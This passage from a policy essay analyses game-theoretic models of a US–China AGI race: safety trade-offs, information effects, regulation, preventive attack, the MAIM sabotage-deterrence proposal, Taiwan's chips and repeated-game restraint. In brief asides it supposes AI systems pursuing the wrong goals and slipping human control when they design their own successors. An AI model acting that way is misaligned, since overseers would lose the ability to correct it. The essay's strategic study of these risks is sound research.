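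The leader in this model always takes as much care as its lead allows, because it knows the danger and gains nothing from finishing early. A real government might doubt the danger, or want the economic benefits a year sooner. It would then use less of its lead for safety than the formula predicts.

### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and his co-authors compare three situations. In the first, which they think resembles real AI research, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Their reason is that organisations know their budgets and staff but not how hard AI is to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows everyone's.

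If two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 both know nothing, each chooses complete safety, so the chance of disaster is zero. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but it would also bring a 10 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

If each team knows its own capability, *c*, its best choice of safety level is *s* = *c*/2. A team with a capability of 2 takes every precaution, while a team with a capability of 0.5 takes more risk and chooses a safety level of 0.25. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3, and the chance of disaster is 33 per cent.

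If both sides' capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. In a quarter of cases the lead is at least 1 and there is no danger. In the other three quarters, safety averages 0.44, so the overall chance of disaster is 42 per cent.

Two examples show where the extra danger comes from. If the teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8 and each team knows only its own, the stronger team assumes that it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.95. Once it learns that its lead is only 0.1, it lowers its safety level to 0.1. If the capabilities are instead 1.4 and 0.2, the stronger team chooses 0.7 when it knows only its own capability, and complete safety once it learns how far behind the other team is. A team becomes more careful when it learns that its lead is large and more reckless when it learns that its lead is small, and with these numbers the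 second effect is larger.

| Chance of disaster with two teams | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last row, where corner-cutting matters more and enmity is moderate, public information is safer than private information. A team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above one third, while a team that can see it is far ahead may take every precaution. Having no information is still the safest of the three. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the figures in the first row rise to 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

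These results depend on the rule that the higher score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models races that vary in decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. The exponent *r* has a similar role in the contest model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. The paper finds the same two opposing effects of information, but in its model public information is less dangerous than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to win outright therefore has more reason to fear public information than someone who expects a long contest between similar systems.

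Secrecy has its own dangers, because states that lack information rarely assume they are level with their rivals. They may overestimate them, as American analysts did with Soviet missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival puts too much effort into capability and too little into safety. They also cite a model in which a state that learns it is far behind gives up, which makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

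A leading state might reveal its position only when its lead is wide, but a rival that noticed this habit would take silence as a sign that the race was close.

### Close rivals and desperate ones

In Armstrong's model, a wider gap between two teams that can see each other is never more dangerous than a narrow one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a wider gap can be more dangerous. In its model, each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may learn enough to move up a level in any period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the top level the technology is completely safe and certain to work, so a state that expects to get there has a reason to wait. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if either causes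 a disaster.

A simplified version with one attempt shows when the laggard will gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, which brings a loss of *e*. If it deploys hastily, it has a 39 per cent chance of winning, an 11 per cent chance of a disaster, which brings a loss of 1, and a 50 per cent chance of failing and losing anyway. The expected loss from deploying is 0.11 + 0.5*e*, so the gamble is worthwhile if *e* is above 0.22. If the laggard's technology were so poor that it had only a 4 per cent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, *e* would have to be above 0.73.

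A hostile and fairly capable laggard is therefore the most dangerous kind. Stafford and his co-authors compare it to a runner too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by taking a short cut. If the laggard catches up, the race may become safer, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, catching up cuts the risk of each deployment from 11 to 1 per cent. A laggard that is less hostile, or too weak to have much chance, waits instead, and then the gap is safer than a tie.

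A leader that expects the laggard to gamble may also take risks, sometimes deploying early to end the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. Export controls that widen a lead could therefore make the race safer if they left the rival no chance of winning, but more dangerous if the rival still had a small chance.

Safety research can backfire too. In one example with fairly low enmity (*e* = 0.3), the researchers vary the risk of a state deploying the most powerful version of its AI it can build, and look at the safest outcome the two states could settle on.

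| Risk of disaster from each full-power deployment | While one state is ahead | If the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait | Both deploy a weaker, safer version |
| About 17% to 20% | Laggard waits, leader deploys a weaker version | Both deploy at full power |
| Below about 17% | Both deploy at full power | Both deploy at full power |

A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 per cent can raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, because both states stop holding back. Once both are deploying at full power, any further improvement helps. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using their most dangerous systems already, so making those systems safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk.

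This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan. A leader that spent half of its lead on safety research might make its system just safe enough to tempt it into deploying, and a rival that obtained the results might be tempted too.

### When rules help

A government can also make its own companies more careful by regulating them. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) worked out when this would help. Their simulated teams race towards a large prize and copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe teams work faster but risk a setback that means losing everything they have won. Under regulation, an inspector may catch an unsafe team and take away its earnings for that round.

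Suppose cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast but brings a probability *p* of a setback. If both teams cut corners, they win prizes 1.5 times as fast but keep them only with probability 1 − *p*. Both would be better off working safely if 1.5(1 − *p*) were less than 1, which means *p* above about 33 per cent.

A team deciding alone will be careful only if the danger is much greater, because a safe team never beats an unsafe one. If the prize is worth 1 and a team is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe opponent, a safe team gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, for an average of 0.25. An unsafe team averages 1.125(1 − *p*). Being safe gives the higher average only when *p* is above 78 per cent.

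Regulation therefore helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, teams are careful without regulation, and below it, regulation delays a benefit that was worth the risk. With more than two teams, the upper limit rises because one team that cuts corners can beat all the others. These figures apply to a short race, where the final prize matters most. In a long race, earnings along the way matter more and safe teams tend to do well. If the risk is low enough, the best policy may then be to encourage more risk-taking.

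Han and his co-authors report that their results hold when a setback also harms the other teams. But in their model a setback only destroys winnings, so the 33 per cent figure would be far too high for a disaster that killed people. No inspector has authority over two rival governments, so these rules could apply between states only if both agreed to them.

### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

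In RAND's model, a larger shared catastrophe makes mutual restraint more stable. Tan reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. He describes two states that are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the system is safe, wins a prize worth *V*, while the follower gets almost none of it. If the system is unsafe, both states lose *D*. With *π* as the chance that it is safe, and ignoring the follower's share, the payoffs are

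Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better than following if *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, whatever the size of *D*. But leading is better than having no AGI only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In this range, a state deploys although it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by coming second.

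Suppose *π* is 80 per cent, *I* is 1 and *D* is 20. The suicide region then runs from 1.25 to 6.25. If *D* doubles to 40, it runs from 1.25 to 11.25. The lower limit stays the same, so the worse catastrophe doesn't make anyone deploy sooner. But the rivals still go ahead with some deployments that are no longer worth the risk.

The conflict with RAND disappears once we include the possibility that nobody deploys. Let that be worth 0, set *V* at 5, and assume that if both states try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. With *D* = 20, the payoffs are:

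| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **A deploys** | −1, −4 | −2.5, −2.5 |

This is a coordination game. A state should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to wait. Raising *D* from 20 to 40 lowers that threshold to 23 per cent, so the larger catastrophe makes restraint easier, as in RAND's model. But if a state is certain that its rival is about to deploy, it gains 1.5 by deploying too, whichever value *D* takes, which is Tan's result. He explains the difference similarly, saying that RAND models the choice before a race begins, while he models a race in which the rival is already accelerating.

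A state's choice depends on how much of the catastrophe it would avoid by staying out. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first survives. There, the prize would have to be worth more to justify an attack, and the more destructive the war would be, the more the prize would have to be worth.

| If a state stays out | Who suffers the catastrophe | Effect of doubling *D* from 20 to 40 |
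|---|---|---|
| Nuclear standoff | Nobody | Prize needed to justify attacking rises from 6.25 to 11.25 |
| AGI race, rival deploys anyway | Both, if the system is unsafe | Prize needed to justify deploying stays at 1.25 |
| AGI race, rival stays out too | Nobody | Trust needed for restraint falls from 60% to 23% |

Tan's result also requires the danger to be the same whether or not the second state competes, but his own discussion of monitoring suggests that it might not be. He argues that a leader can ignore the competition and put safety first if it knows that its rival can't deploy for a long time. A state that visibly dropped out would give the leader that assurance. Suppose this gave the leader enough time to raise the chance of a safe system from 80 to 95 per cent. With *D* = 20, the state that dropped out would expect to lose 1, compared with 2.5 if it kept racing. However, Tan values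 second place at zero, and it may be worse than that if the winner means to dominate the other state.

Tan expects better information from monitoring to calm a race while the follower is far behind, but to speed it up near the end. If the follower discovers that its rival is about to deploy, he expects it to rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends partly on the belief that a democracy would handle AGI more responsibly than its rival. In Tan's model, that belief is a reason to hurry. If a state thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, then with *D* = 20 it should deploy first to stop the rival from deploying, even if AGI is worth nothing to it. Here a larger catastrophe does make states deploy sooner. If each state thinks it is the more careful one, both will hurry, and at least one will be wrong. Tan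 infers that a serious accident short of extinction would not end the race by itself, and might speed it up. But judging by the coordination game, an accident could help both states hold back if it happened before either was sure that the other would deploy.

Tan places the current race between the United States and China inside the suicide region. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured the prize, the danger or how bad ruin would be. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race at an expected loss only when the market exceeds a critical size.

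### What people do in an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the regulation model, tested some of these ideas on 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. The player ahead at the end won a prize but might lose everything. The chance of that loss rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

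The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and a separate measure of each player's appetite for risk didn't predict unsafe choices. The first result is also a problem for the researchers' simplified model of the game. At 90 per cent, the model has a single equilibrium, in which players start safe and then copy their opponent, while at 60 per cent unsafe opening moves are stable. The model fitted the results best when the researchers allowed for a great deal of random behaviour.

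The evidence about leaders comes from an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing these results. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, a lead was not associated with greater caution. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because his leader would have got ahead by racing. The opponent's previous choice was a more reliable predictor than a lead, and players were more likely to choose unsafe development after the other player had done so.

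The experiment did not test the effects of information, because everyone could see the other player's moves, progress and accumulated risk. It also could not settle the question between RAND and Tan, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. It included no regulator and no technology that became safer during the race. The paper also reviews older experiments on contests, which found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes more of the prize. That fits the prediction about desperate laggards, but the participants were individuals playing for small sums, while a government has advisers, rival ministries and far more to lose.

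The Manhattan Project is the closest historical test of whether a state with a secure lead slows down. Germany was no longer a rival by the spring of 1945, but the United States still detonated the first atomic bomb in July. According to Stafford and colleagues, physicists worried until then that the explosion might cause a global catastrophe. Calculations had suggested that the danger was remote, however, and the war against Japan gave Washington another reason to hurry.

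## Would a state that is falling behind attack or sabotage instead?

A state that can't win the race can still try to stop the leader. A preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, can range from secretly damaging the rival's computers to open war. Fear of such an attack could keep the leading state from racing. It could also lead that state to hide its work, move it underground or finish sooner.

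### Why fight now?

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is almost always some bargain they would both prefer to it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that one reason states sometimes fight anyway is that they can't rely on promises about the future. A state that is growing stronger can promise to keep treating its neighbour well, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong. The neighbour may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

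Suppose two states are dividing influence worth 100 in total, of which 4 comes in the next year and 96 in all the years after that. The laggard has an even chance of winning a war today, and the war would do it damage worth 10, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40. Its rival is about to go through an intelligence explosion, after which the laggard would have only a 5 per cent chance of winning and could get nothing by threatening to fight. The rival could hand over all of this year's influence to keep the peace, but that is worth only 4, so the laggard does better by attacking. Both sides would be better off if the rival permanently gave the laggard influence worth 45, but the laggard has no reason to believe that it would.

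Whether the rival can prevent an attack depends on how fast the laggard's chance of winning falls. If it fell from 50 to 48 per cent over the year, the laggard could still get about 36 by fighting next year. Together with this year's 4, that is slightly more than the 40 it could get by fighting now, so the rival can offer enough to keep the peace. With these numbers, the rival cannot compensate the laggard for a fall of more than about 2.1 percentage points in the first year. An intelligence explosion could cause a much larger fall.

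In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that great powers are most likely to start major wars when they are still strong but expect a deep decline that they can't reverse. Germany's fear of Russian growth before 1914 is one of his main cases. China fits this pattern only partly. It is behind in AI but has been gaining on the United States in other kinds of power, so it has a reason to wait unless it thinks an AI lead would outweigh everything else. Oscar Delaney notes in his review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that Russia may have more reason to attack because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

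The leader could try to make its promises believable. Delaney suggests that the United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would also need some way to check that the safeguard was real.

### Attacking a nuclear power

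Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive. If fighting lowered the laggard's payoff by 70 instead of 10, war would be worth −20 to it, and even a bad peace would be better. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless, and cite a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND on the risks of preventive attack. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

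A state might also hope that a small attack wouldn't lead to a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman point out that the victim would also fear nuclear war, so the attacker might expect a restrained response. Having non-nuclear ways to attack could therefore make an attack more likely.

The table below compares the average loss an attack would prevent with the average loss it would risk. Its numbers are invented. Domination by a rival counts as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 200.

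| | Chance that the rival's project leads to domination | Chance that the attack stops it | Loss prevented | Chance of nuclear war | Loss risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 50% | 15 | 2% | 4 |
| Missile strike | 30% | 60% | 18 | 20% | 40 |
| Missile strike after strong evidence | 90% | 60% | 54 | 20% | 40 |

At 30 per cent, covert sabotage is better than waiting, but a missile strike is worse. At 90 per cent, a missile strike is also better than waiting, unless the state thinks nuclear war is at least 2.7 times as bad as domination. But by the time the state has strong evidence, the rival may have used its AI to improve its defences.

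According to Katzke and Futerman, a race to superintelligence avoids this danger only if the rival doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, doesn't know about the project, or believes it can win. They think the first condition contradicts the usual case for racing, which assumes that states understand the stakes. They doubt that anyone could hide so large a project. If the rival believes it can win, the race is close, and the leader can't count on victory.

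### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states can use the threat of sabotage to keep one another in check. In their account, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state tries. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

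A state that is falling behind could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that states are already in this situation, because large AI projects are easy to find and damage. They separately argue that governments should keep it that way, so that the great powers develop AI slowly and none gets far ahead.

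For the threat of sabotage to deter a rival, a state must be able to see what that rival is doing, and both must know roughly what would provoke an attack. Sabotage must also be effective and not lead to a larger war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that nuclear deterrence meets such conditions much better than deterrence over AI. Their comparison builds partly on Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr's commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*.

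### Knowing when to strike

A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but AI improves a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney ask how much progress would be too much. A state could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. It could also hide the work or spread it across many sites, and a rival that could see the data centres might still not know how dangerous the AI inside them was.

Hendrycks's proposed red line, the point at which sabotage would be justified, is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects this stage to last for months, long enough for another state to notice and interfere. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this stage might pass too quickly and that waiting for it would leave almost no room for error. A model trained to be a better programmer may also become a better AI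 researcher without anyone intending it, and its abilities can keep improving after training. AI already does part of its developers' research, so it may never be clear when the research becomes "fully automated".

In a later review, Delaney replies that a red line can deter without being precise. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the uncertainty makes it more careful. Small attacks could also show where the line is before anyone resorts to large ones. This reply works best if the leading state knows that its project alarms its rivals. A government that sees its AI programme as ordinary business might take the first act of sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

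Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis sees this as circular, because a state needs a credible threat to get inspections, but its threat to enforce a limit isn't credible until inspections let it monitor that limit. It might instead have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which the other side would regard as blackmail. He would prefer limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Those activities are easier to see, but limiting them would also delay many of AI's benefits.

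Critics also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that national security officials will understand the stakes. They add that even a country's allies would have reason to worry if it let AI design its own successors with very little human oversight, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

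### Would sabotage work?

Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay an AI project without stopping it. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version of a model if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue, but more slowly. He admits the sample is small.

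A delay might be enough for the saboteur. Suppose a leader is six months from having automated researchers and its rival is a year away. If sabotage delays the leader by six months, both will get there at the same time. Without the sabotage, the leader would have had a six-month head start, and with a tenfold speed-up it would have made five years' worth of progress in that time. But a delay doesn't help a state whose main fear is that somebody will lose control of AI, unless the developers use the extra time to make it safer.

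Stealing the leader's model could achieve much the same thing as attack or sabotage, with less danger of war. In replies under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of *Superintelligence Strategy* counts theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap in capability. Theft works less well for a country with too few chips to make full use of the stolen model.

### Who would back down?

An attack on AI data centres could provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US nuclear posture review as saying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that American domination was less dangerous than a nuclear war, and an American president who expected this would have little reason to stop. As Delaney notes, China has also issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so Washington might mistake a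 real threat for a bluff.

The United States would also have a lot to lose. Delaney expects American voters to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. If China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to agree to a joint slowdown. But a president might still refuse for fear of looking weak.

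He breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps and gives a rough probability for each, assuming that the earlier steps hold:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

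Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. If each were 80 per cent, the product would be 51 per cent. The chance of an attack is higher than 25 per cent. Delaney's figures give a 42 per cent chance that China both fears losing its power and attacks. That leaves about a 17 per cent chance that the United States suffers a damaging attack and keeps going, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a wider war.

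In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A state can protect its sites so that an attack seems unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example by being more open or sharing technology. Threatening retaliation is least useful against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mazarr is more critical of relying on threats, and in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* he recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

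### When both sides choose sabotage

The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries choose once. They would get the highest economic growth by cooperating, but sabotage is each side's best choice, so both sabotage.

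Suppose each country gets a payoff of 10 if neither sabotages the other, and sabotage lowers the victim's payoff by 5 and raises the attacker's by 2. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Root.) A country that sabotages a peaceful rival gets 12. If both sabotage, each gets 7, which is better than the 5 a country gets if it is attacked and does nothing. Each country therefore does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both always sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, by contrast, the threat of an attack is supposed to make the attack unnecessary.

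Root then adds the possibility that AGI will lead to "wonder weapons", lets the countries play repeatedly, and allows pre-emptive strikes. Each change makes the competition more intense and less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, because countries that expect to meet again can usually punish each other for breaking an agreement. With the numbers above, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough to keep the peace if there is always at least a 40 per cent chance of another round. But if a wonder weapon might soon end the contest, that chance could fall below 40 per cent, and the threat would no longer be enough.

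Finally, Root adds dangers that build up over time and affect both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that pursue the wrong goals. These can create conditions for the two countries to cooperate against the spread of AGI. In the illustration, suppose sabotage by either country makes AI development so secretive and hasty that it lowers both countries' payoffs by a further 3. A lone saboteur then gets 9, less than the 10 it would get by leaving its rival alone. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which a country does better by holding back only if it is more than two thirds confident that the other will too. Root therefore reaches much the same conclusion as the models of racing, which is that cooperation becomes possible when both sides fear a shared disaster enough.

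### Taiwan

A country could also slow its rival's AI by cutting off the supply of chips. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as the laggard and plans to double its stock next year with chips from Taiwan, while the laggard increases its own stock by half with chips from its own factories. The leader will then have about 13 times as many chips as the laggard. If a blockade stops the Taiwanese shipments, the leader will have less than seven times as many.

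American export controls increase China's temptation to disrupt Taiwan's chip production, because a country that can't buy the best Taiwanese chips loses less when production stops. China would still lose a lot, because it imports large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan and its companies use restricted chips through foreign data centres. An invasion or blockade could also lead to war with the United States.

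A blockade of Taiwan would also do little to stop an intelligence explosion that had already begun. The leader would keep the chips it had, and better software could make them much more productive. A blockade would therefore be most useful years before a breakthrough, when the evidence for one is weakest. New chip factories in America will gradually make a blockade less useful, which could tempt China to act sooner.

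China has other reasons to want Taiwan, and AI would probably be only one consideration in a decision to attack. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Conversely, Delaney notes that attacking AI sites on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

### Could a faster race be safer?

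Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous time may be the long period before AGI arrives, when states don't know how capable their rivals are, what they intend or what would provoke them. She compares it to the early nuclear age, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. If AGI came sooner, and governments could follow one another's progress, there would be less time for such mistakes.

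She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to predict how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade, and rivals that used similar methods might come to similar conclusions. They would need to agree on common ways of testing their systems and reporting the results, but they wouldn't need to share the systems. She acknowledges that the systems could repeat human mistakes or invent facts, and that leaders might trust them too much.

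Kreps assumes that states can see signs of progress such as test results and the size of training runs, but she recognises that a state that reveals its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that fierce competition already leads companies to neglect safety, and that the speed of change will make international crises likely. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, so he might see a long delay where Kreps sees acceleration.

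Her argument is strongest for wars that begin with a mistake. It is weaker for preventive war, because in Fearon's reasoning a state can attack even when it understands the situation perfectly. In the example at the start, both sides knew the odds, and the laggard attacked because it couldn't trust how its rival would act later. Better information would have helped only if it had shown that the change would be smaller or slower than the laggard feared. Faster progress makes the problem worse by giving the leader less time to compensate its rival.

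Tan and a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, both warn that each side may release an unsafe AGI to stop the other from doing so first. The threat of sabotage could add to this danger, because a leading state that expects an attack soon has a reason to finish its AGI before the attack comes.

### Paying for protection

In the contest model, if sabotage destroys the same share of what both sides buy, their chances of winning don't change. Two states that each have $4 trillion at stake will still spend $1 trillion each, but get less for the money. This resembles Abecassis's war games, in which both sides carry on at a slower pace.

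One-sided sabotage has a larger effect. If B can destroy half of what A buys but A can't do the same to B, each spends about $0.89 trillion. A's chance of winning falls from 50 to 33 per cent, and its expected gain falls from $1 trillion to about $0.44 trillion. A should therefore be willing to pay up to $0.56 trillion for complete protection, more than half of what it would spend on the race if there were no sabotage.

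That money could pay for guards, spare power supplies, underground sites or ways to spread training over many data centres. But building underground takes time, which could let the rival catch up. Spreading chips out makes them harder to destroy in one attack but may slow training, and it gives the state more sites to guard. Secrecy makes an attack harder to plan, but the rival may assume the worst about what it can't see.

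Delaney suggests that governments that want MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places, away from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing and stop it without missiles. This would be hard to defend in a legislature, because weaker security would also help spies steal the technology. A government that preferred to race would instead strengthen its data centres, spread out its training and promise severe retaliation.

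*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States spend on defence without trying to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Being second would then be less dangerous. In the contest model, that lowers the stake, so states have less reason to race. A state that is behind but well defended also has less reason to attack.

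If the leading state starts moving its data centres underground when automated research is only a year away, its rival may conclude that this is its last chance to strike. Building such defences several years earlier, while the AI is still too weak to frighten anyone, would be less provocative.

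## What could make restraint a rational choice?

The threat of retaliation can keep the peace between states that expect to meet again, but the threat weakens if the contest may soon end. Abraham and colleagues apply this idea to racing in a second version of their RAND model, in which the game can end in any round.

### RAND's repeated race

In each round, each country chooses restraint or racing. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive, and the countries collect interim benefits from the AI they already have and choose again. If AGI arrives, they get the payoffs of the one-shot model and the game ends. The interim payoff is *C* for each country if both restrain, *D* for each if both race, and *F* for a country that races alone. Both countries promise to restrain, and if either breaks the promise, both race until AGI arrives.

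Abraham and colleagues keep the model general, so the numbers here are illustrative. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which the gain from racing is 2.4 and the expected harm *c* is 1. Let *C* be 1, *D* be 0.8 and *F* be 1.2, so that a country racing alone does best in the short run, perhaps because its companies skip tests and sell their products sooner. A country that keeps the agreement can expect

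6 + *C* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where *p*/(1 − *p*) is the average number of rounds that pass without AGI. A country that cheats gets one round of racing alone, followed by mutual racing:

(1 − *p*) × 7.4 + *p* × (*F* + 5 + *D* × *p*/(1 − *p*))

If *p* is 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 15 and cheating is worth 12.8, so restraint holds. If *p* is 0.5, keeping the agreement is worth 7 and cheating is worth 7.2, so restraint fails. If each round lasts a year, these values of *p* correspond to expecting AGI in about ten years and about two years. Restraint becomes the better choice when *p* rises above roughly 0.57, which corresponds to expecting AGI in a little over two years.

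Restraint depends on the threat of punishment. If the rival would keep restraining itself no matter what, racing alone would be worth 18.2 when *p* is 0.9, and no country would keep its promise.

An agreement therefore gets harder to keep as AGI seems nearer, and expecting it to collapse later can make it collapse now. Suppose both countries know that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving this year and a 50 per cent chance every year after that. Both expect the agreement to collapse next year, so neither can deter cheating this year by threatening to end it. Restraint this year is worth 6.7 and cheating is worth 7.0, so both race immediately. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* fixed but acknowledge that in practice it may change as the technology advances. Governments that don't know when AGI will be close might keep an agreement longer than those that do.

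If leaders think the danger is greater than the gain from racing, it matters much less how long AGI takes to arrive. They are then in a coordination game, where each country does better by keeping its promise of restraint as long as the other does, even if AGI is certain to arrive this round.

### Four ways to strengthen an agreement

The same model can be used to sort proposals for restraint by what they change. The table starts from the case where restraint narrowly fails, with a 50 per cent chance of AGI each year, and changes one thing at a time.

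| What changes | Example | Keeping the agreement | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7 | 7.2 |
| Countries share the benefits | First place is worth 9 instead of 10, second place 3 instead of 2 | 7 | 6.9 |
| Both see more danger | Expected harm is 1.5 instead of 1 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Limits on computing power make speed less useful | A restrained country beats a racing one 30% of the time instead of 20% | 7 | 6.8 |
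| Inspectors catch cheating sooner | Within a month instead of a year | 7.4 | 6.3 |

Small changes are enough in this example because it starts so close to the dividing line. If first place were worth 100, none of the changes in the table would be enough.

Limits on computing power would also delay AGI. If they halved its chance of arriving each year, from 50 to 25 per cent, that alone would make the agreement worth 9 to a country that kept it and 8.3 to one that cheated. Public anger could also make racing less rewarding, even without a treaty. Abraham and colleagues mention that hasty development could cause minor accidents and a backlash that slows the country down.

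Evidence of danger has to convince both governments, since either could start a race if it remained sceptical. Joint tests of the same model would be more persuasive than a warning from a rival, because each side could see the dangerous behaviour first-hand.

### Sharing the benefits

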